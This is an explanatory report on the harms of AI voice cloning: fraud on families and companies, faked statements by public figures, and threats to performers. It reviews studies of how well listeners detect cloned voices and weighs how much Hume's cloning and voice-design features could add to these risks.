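A cloned voice can help a criminal steal money, make a public figure appear to say something they never said, or let a business use a performer's voice without permission. In the best-documented cases, the tool came from another company or nobody has publicly identified it. Any estimate of how much Hume's products add to these harms therefore relies mostly on inference.

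### Fraud on families and companies

One morning in May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying and saying she was scared. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that Del Mastro followed the man's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, though her daughter was at work the whole time.

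Arshad doesn't name a cloning tool or mention any analysis of the audio, and the police were still investigating. The evidence for a clone is that a mother recognized the voice, which is hard to dismiss. But criminals staged fake kidnappings by telephone before voice cloning existed, so the voice could also have been a human accomplice's.

It is hard to say how common such calls are. In a survey Arshad cites, Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that scams of all kinds cost 15 million American adults about $68 billion in 2025. About 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. That category is broader than cloned voices, and victims don't always realize that a scammer used AI.

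Companies can lose far more in a single fraud. In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men who allegedly used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) states that police in Spain and the United Kingdom had arrested the men between June and September, and that extradition requests were pending. No court has ruled on the allegations.

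ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the alleged method. An employee, often in accounting, received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The men used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes their face, in a phone or video call. The supposed executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated, and the lawyer gave payment instructions. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California and a bank in Rhode Island.

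The prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence" in their announcement but do not name the tools, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out. Besides a cloned voice, the alleged deception relied on forged emails, a demand for secrecy and a handwritten script for the lawyer's call. Most employees would never have heard the real lawyer speak, so probably only the executive's voice had to be a good copy.

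### False statements by public figures

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician named Paul Carpenter made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million and the telecommunications company that transmitted it $1 million.

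A fake can also target a few people in private. In mid-2025, around the time Hume opened cloning to customers, an unknown person used an AI copy of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to deceive government officials. *I spoke with an AI version of myself* (Wright, 2025), a ZDNET review of Hume's cloning, cites the case as an example of what experts fear but doesn't say which tool the impostor used.

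### Performers' voices

Cloning can harm a performer even when it deceives nobody. An audiobook publisher could copy a narrator's voice, label the recording as AI-generated and still deprive the narrator of a fee.

In August 2026, more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed Save Our Voices, a British campaign for a statutory right protecting a person's voice. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) reports that the group sent an open letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and launched a petition. Alice Sockett, an audiobook narrator who co-founded the campaign, calls unauthorized cloning an existential threat to the voiceover industry. Denmark has already passed a law that lets people demand the removal of unauthorized AI copies of their voices and seek compensation.

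The article doesn't name a cloning company or describe a particular stolen voice. The campaign's main statistic is that 28% of UK adults believe a voice-cloning scam has targeted them, which measures suspicion more than confirmed scams. The right that the performers want also wouldn't protect them from competition from voice design, because a publisher could invent a narrator who sounds like nobody in particular, and no performer would have a claim.

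### How listeners respond to cloned voices

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, studied whether people are more easily persuaded by voices that resemble their own. According to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research*, she analysed more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and measured how closely each pitcher's timbre matched that of the investors who backed the project. She also analysed more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Campaigns that used a voice close to the average for the target population raised hundreds of dollars more per contributor. She also ran four experiments in which participants listened to advertisements, and they put more trust in similar or familiar voices.

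In the television and crowdfunding data, people who sound alike may also share an accent or a background, so the experiments are better evidence of cause. The university's account doesn't mention any test with cloned voices or fraud. Hyun's warning about scams goes beyond her findings, but it is plausible. Relatives often sound alike, so a clone of a daughter's voice may persuade her mother partly because it resembles the mother's own.

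Barrington and colleagues tested how often people mistake a clone for the real speaker. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people, each from recordings of two prompts. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were synthetic. When they heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%.

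Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

Designed voices may be easier to spot than clones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 50 listeners a mix of 40 real voices, 40 clones and 40 designed voices, again using ElevenLabs. The listeners judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the designed voices to be human. At the time, ElevenLabs' design tool offered only basic settings such as gender, age and accent. Hume's tool worked from detailed descriptions, so its voices might have passed as human more often.

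A larger study suggests that people have become more suspicious without getting better at catching fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on speech from 138 systems. Participants identified 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar 2021 study, but their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. This doubt can make it easier for a politician to dismiss a real recording as fake. Speech from commercial systems and those based on language models was the hardest to detect, with accuracy between 61% and 66%. Octave was both, so its speech was probably among the harder kinds to detect.

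The evidence on training is mixed. Participants in that study improved over successive rounds, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without making them better at identifying AI voices.

Laboratory results may not apply to real calls. *Can You Tell It's AI* (2026) notes that most studies play short, often neutral clips without context. A frightened parent on a poor phone line might miss flaws that a calm participant would catch. But the parent knows the real voice well and can ask a question, while listeners in the two ElevenLabs studies heard strangers and could not interact with them. Hyun advises families to agree on a code word, which works however good the clone is.

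### What Hume's features could add

Live conversation is probably the most important addition. In the call to Del Mastro, the supposed daughter spoke only briefly and a man did the negotiating. The Biden call was a recording. A clone in EVI 3 could answer a worried parent's questions, and a criminal could run many calls at once without speaking on any. But the men charged in New York allegedly impersonated executives in live calls, so live clones would mainly make an existing fraud cheaper and easier to repeat.

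Emotional delivery could be especially useful to scammers who fake kidnappings. They need a terrified voice, but people tend to post calm or cheerful videos of themselves. VentureBeat reported that Octave would make a panicked sentence sound urgent without any instruction. If this also works with a cloned voice, a scammer could turn a holiday video into a plea for help. The emotion might also hide flaws in the clone, because few people know exactly how a relative sounds in a panic. The same feature threatens audiobook narrators in a different way, because publishers pay them for expressive reading.

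Hume's short samples probably add the least to the risk. Arshad cites tests by McAfee in which three seconds of speech produced a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. The noise tolerance Hume claimed for Octave could be more useful to a scammer working from social media clips. Before Octave, Hume's general advice on cloning was to use clear audio with little background noise, and three to five minutes of it even for an instant clone. Tom's Guide still cautioned in 2025 that EVI 3 would not capture much personality from a muffled, monotone clip, but a scammer who needs only a few convincing words may not care about that. Politicians and actors already have hours of clean recordings in public, so noise tolerance would mostly increase the risk to private individuals.

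### Incidents involving Hume

Neither the reporting on these cases nor the press coverage of Hume links a fraud or an unauthorized clone to Hume's tools. This is weak evidence that no such misuse occurred, because victims often have no recording of the phone call and may never learn that the voice was synthetic. Even when police find a clone, they may not be able to tell which company's model made it, particularly without a watermark.

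If investigators publicly named the tool in one fraud out of 20, ten frauds committed with Hume's clones would have about a 60% chance of producing no public link to the company (0.95 to the tenth power). The true rate is unknown, but the Biden call is the only case described above in which the tool is publicly known.

Contrary Research reported that Hume had more than 100,000 customers in November 2025, while ElevenLabs, its main rival, had millions of users. Hume's cloning service was also due to close after about 16 months. With fewer users and less time, it would probably have produced fewer known incidents of misuse than ElevenLabs even if its safeguards were no better.

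The press coverage is also a poor record of misuse because most reviews appeared when the products launched, too early to show what customers did with them.

### What reviewers and analysts concluded

The two most detailed accounts of Hume's cloning disagree about its quality. The interviewer for Tom's Guide called the results "near-perfect" and thought the clone of Ricky Gervais had his dry wit. Wright, who cloned his own voice, thought the copy reproduced his pauses and the creak in his voice but was otherwise an "audio cartoon version" of him. He found it relentlessly cheerful, and it had barely any Australian accent.

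The clone also kept returning to the subject of the reference recording. Wright had talked about Led Zeppelin in one sample, and when he asked about dark matter, the clone compared it to the intangible melody in a song. This would make the clone hard for a scammer to use, although clearer instructions or an outside language model might fix the problem.

Wright's test is better evidence of what an ordinary customer got, because he supplied the recording and chose the questions. Cowen ran the other demonstration and could choose voices that worked well. But Wright is an imperfect judge of the likeness, since people hear their own voices differently than others do. A blind test with his friends would have been more informative about impersonation.

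Reviewers were also impressed by voice design. Tom's Guide's *I test AI every day* called EVI 3 the best attempt at customization its reviewer had seen. The voices tested, which included a fantasy villain and an old-fashioned British game show host, sometimes slipped out of their accents and always sounded slightly like AI to the reviewer. When Octave launched, the headline of Tom's Guide's *Hume AI just unveiled Octave* had called that model "eerily human".

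The Tom's Guide interviewer called The Hume Initiative's guidelines good but subjective, and "only beneficial when followed". The interviewer still concluded that Cowen's team seemed committed to ethics, based on Cowen's own account, including his warning that some people would ignore the guidelines and that the public should be wary of deepfakes on the phone.

VentureBeat also relied on an interview with Cowen, who said in February 2025 that Hume restricted realistic children's voices and "imitations of specific individuals". VentureBeat reported that the company could adjust its restrictions for particular clients on request and was developing safeguards for cloning before a public release. Hume could not have kept a block on all imitations once it released cloning five months later, since a clone imitates a specific individual. It may have kept the restriction for voices made from descriptions,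 but VentureBeat did not report testing the restriction even in February.

Contrary Research, which assessed Hume as a business, was more favourable. It wrote that The Hume Initiative "enforces" its principles and helps to avoid misuse, and it listed responsible AI among the company's opportunities. Its section on risks covers competition, sales, and data and regulation, but not cloning or impersonation. That is a serious omission, because the profile dates from 2026, when Hume had already been selling voice clones for months. Contrary does qualify its praise for Hume's data practices with "if accurately implemented".

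None of these reviewers reported trying to clone someone without permission to see whether Hume would stop them. The academic studies by Barrington and Lavan used ElevenLabs, and Consumer Reports' review did not cover Hume. A useful audit would have included attempts to clone both a celebrity and a consenting volunteer from old recordings, followed by a mock scam to see whether the monitoring caught it. Hume's terms prohibited such tests, and if the service closed as planned, outsiders can no longer run one.
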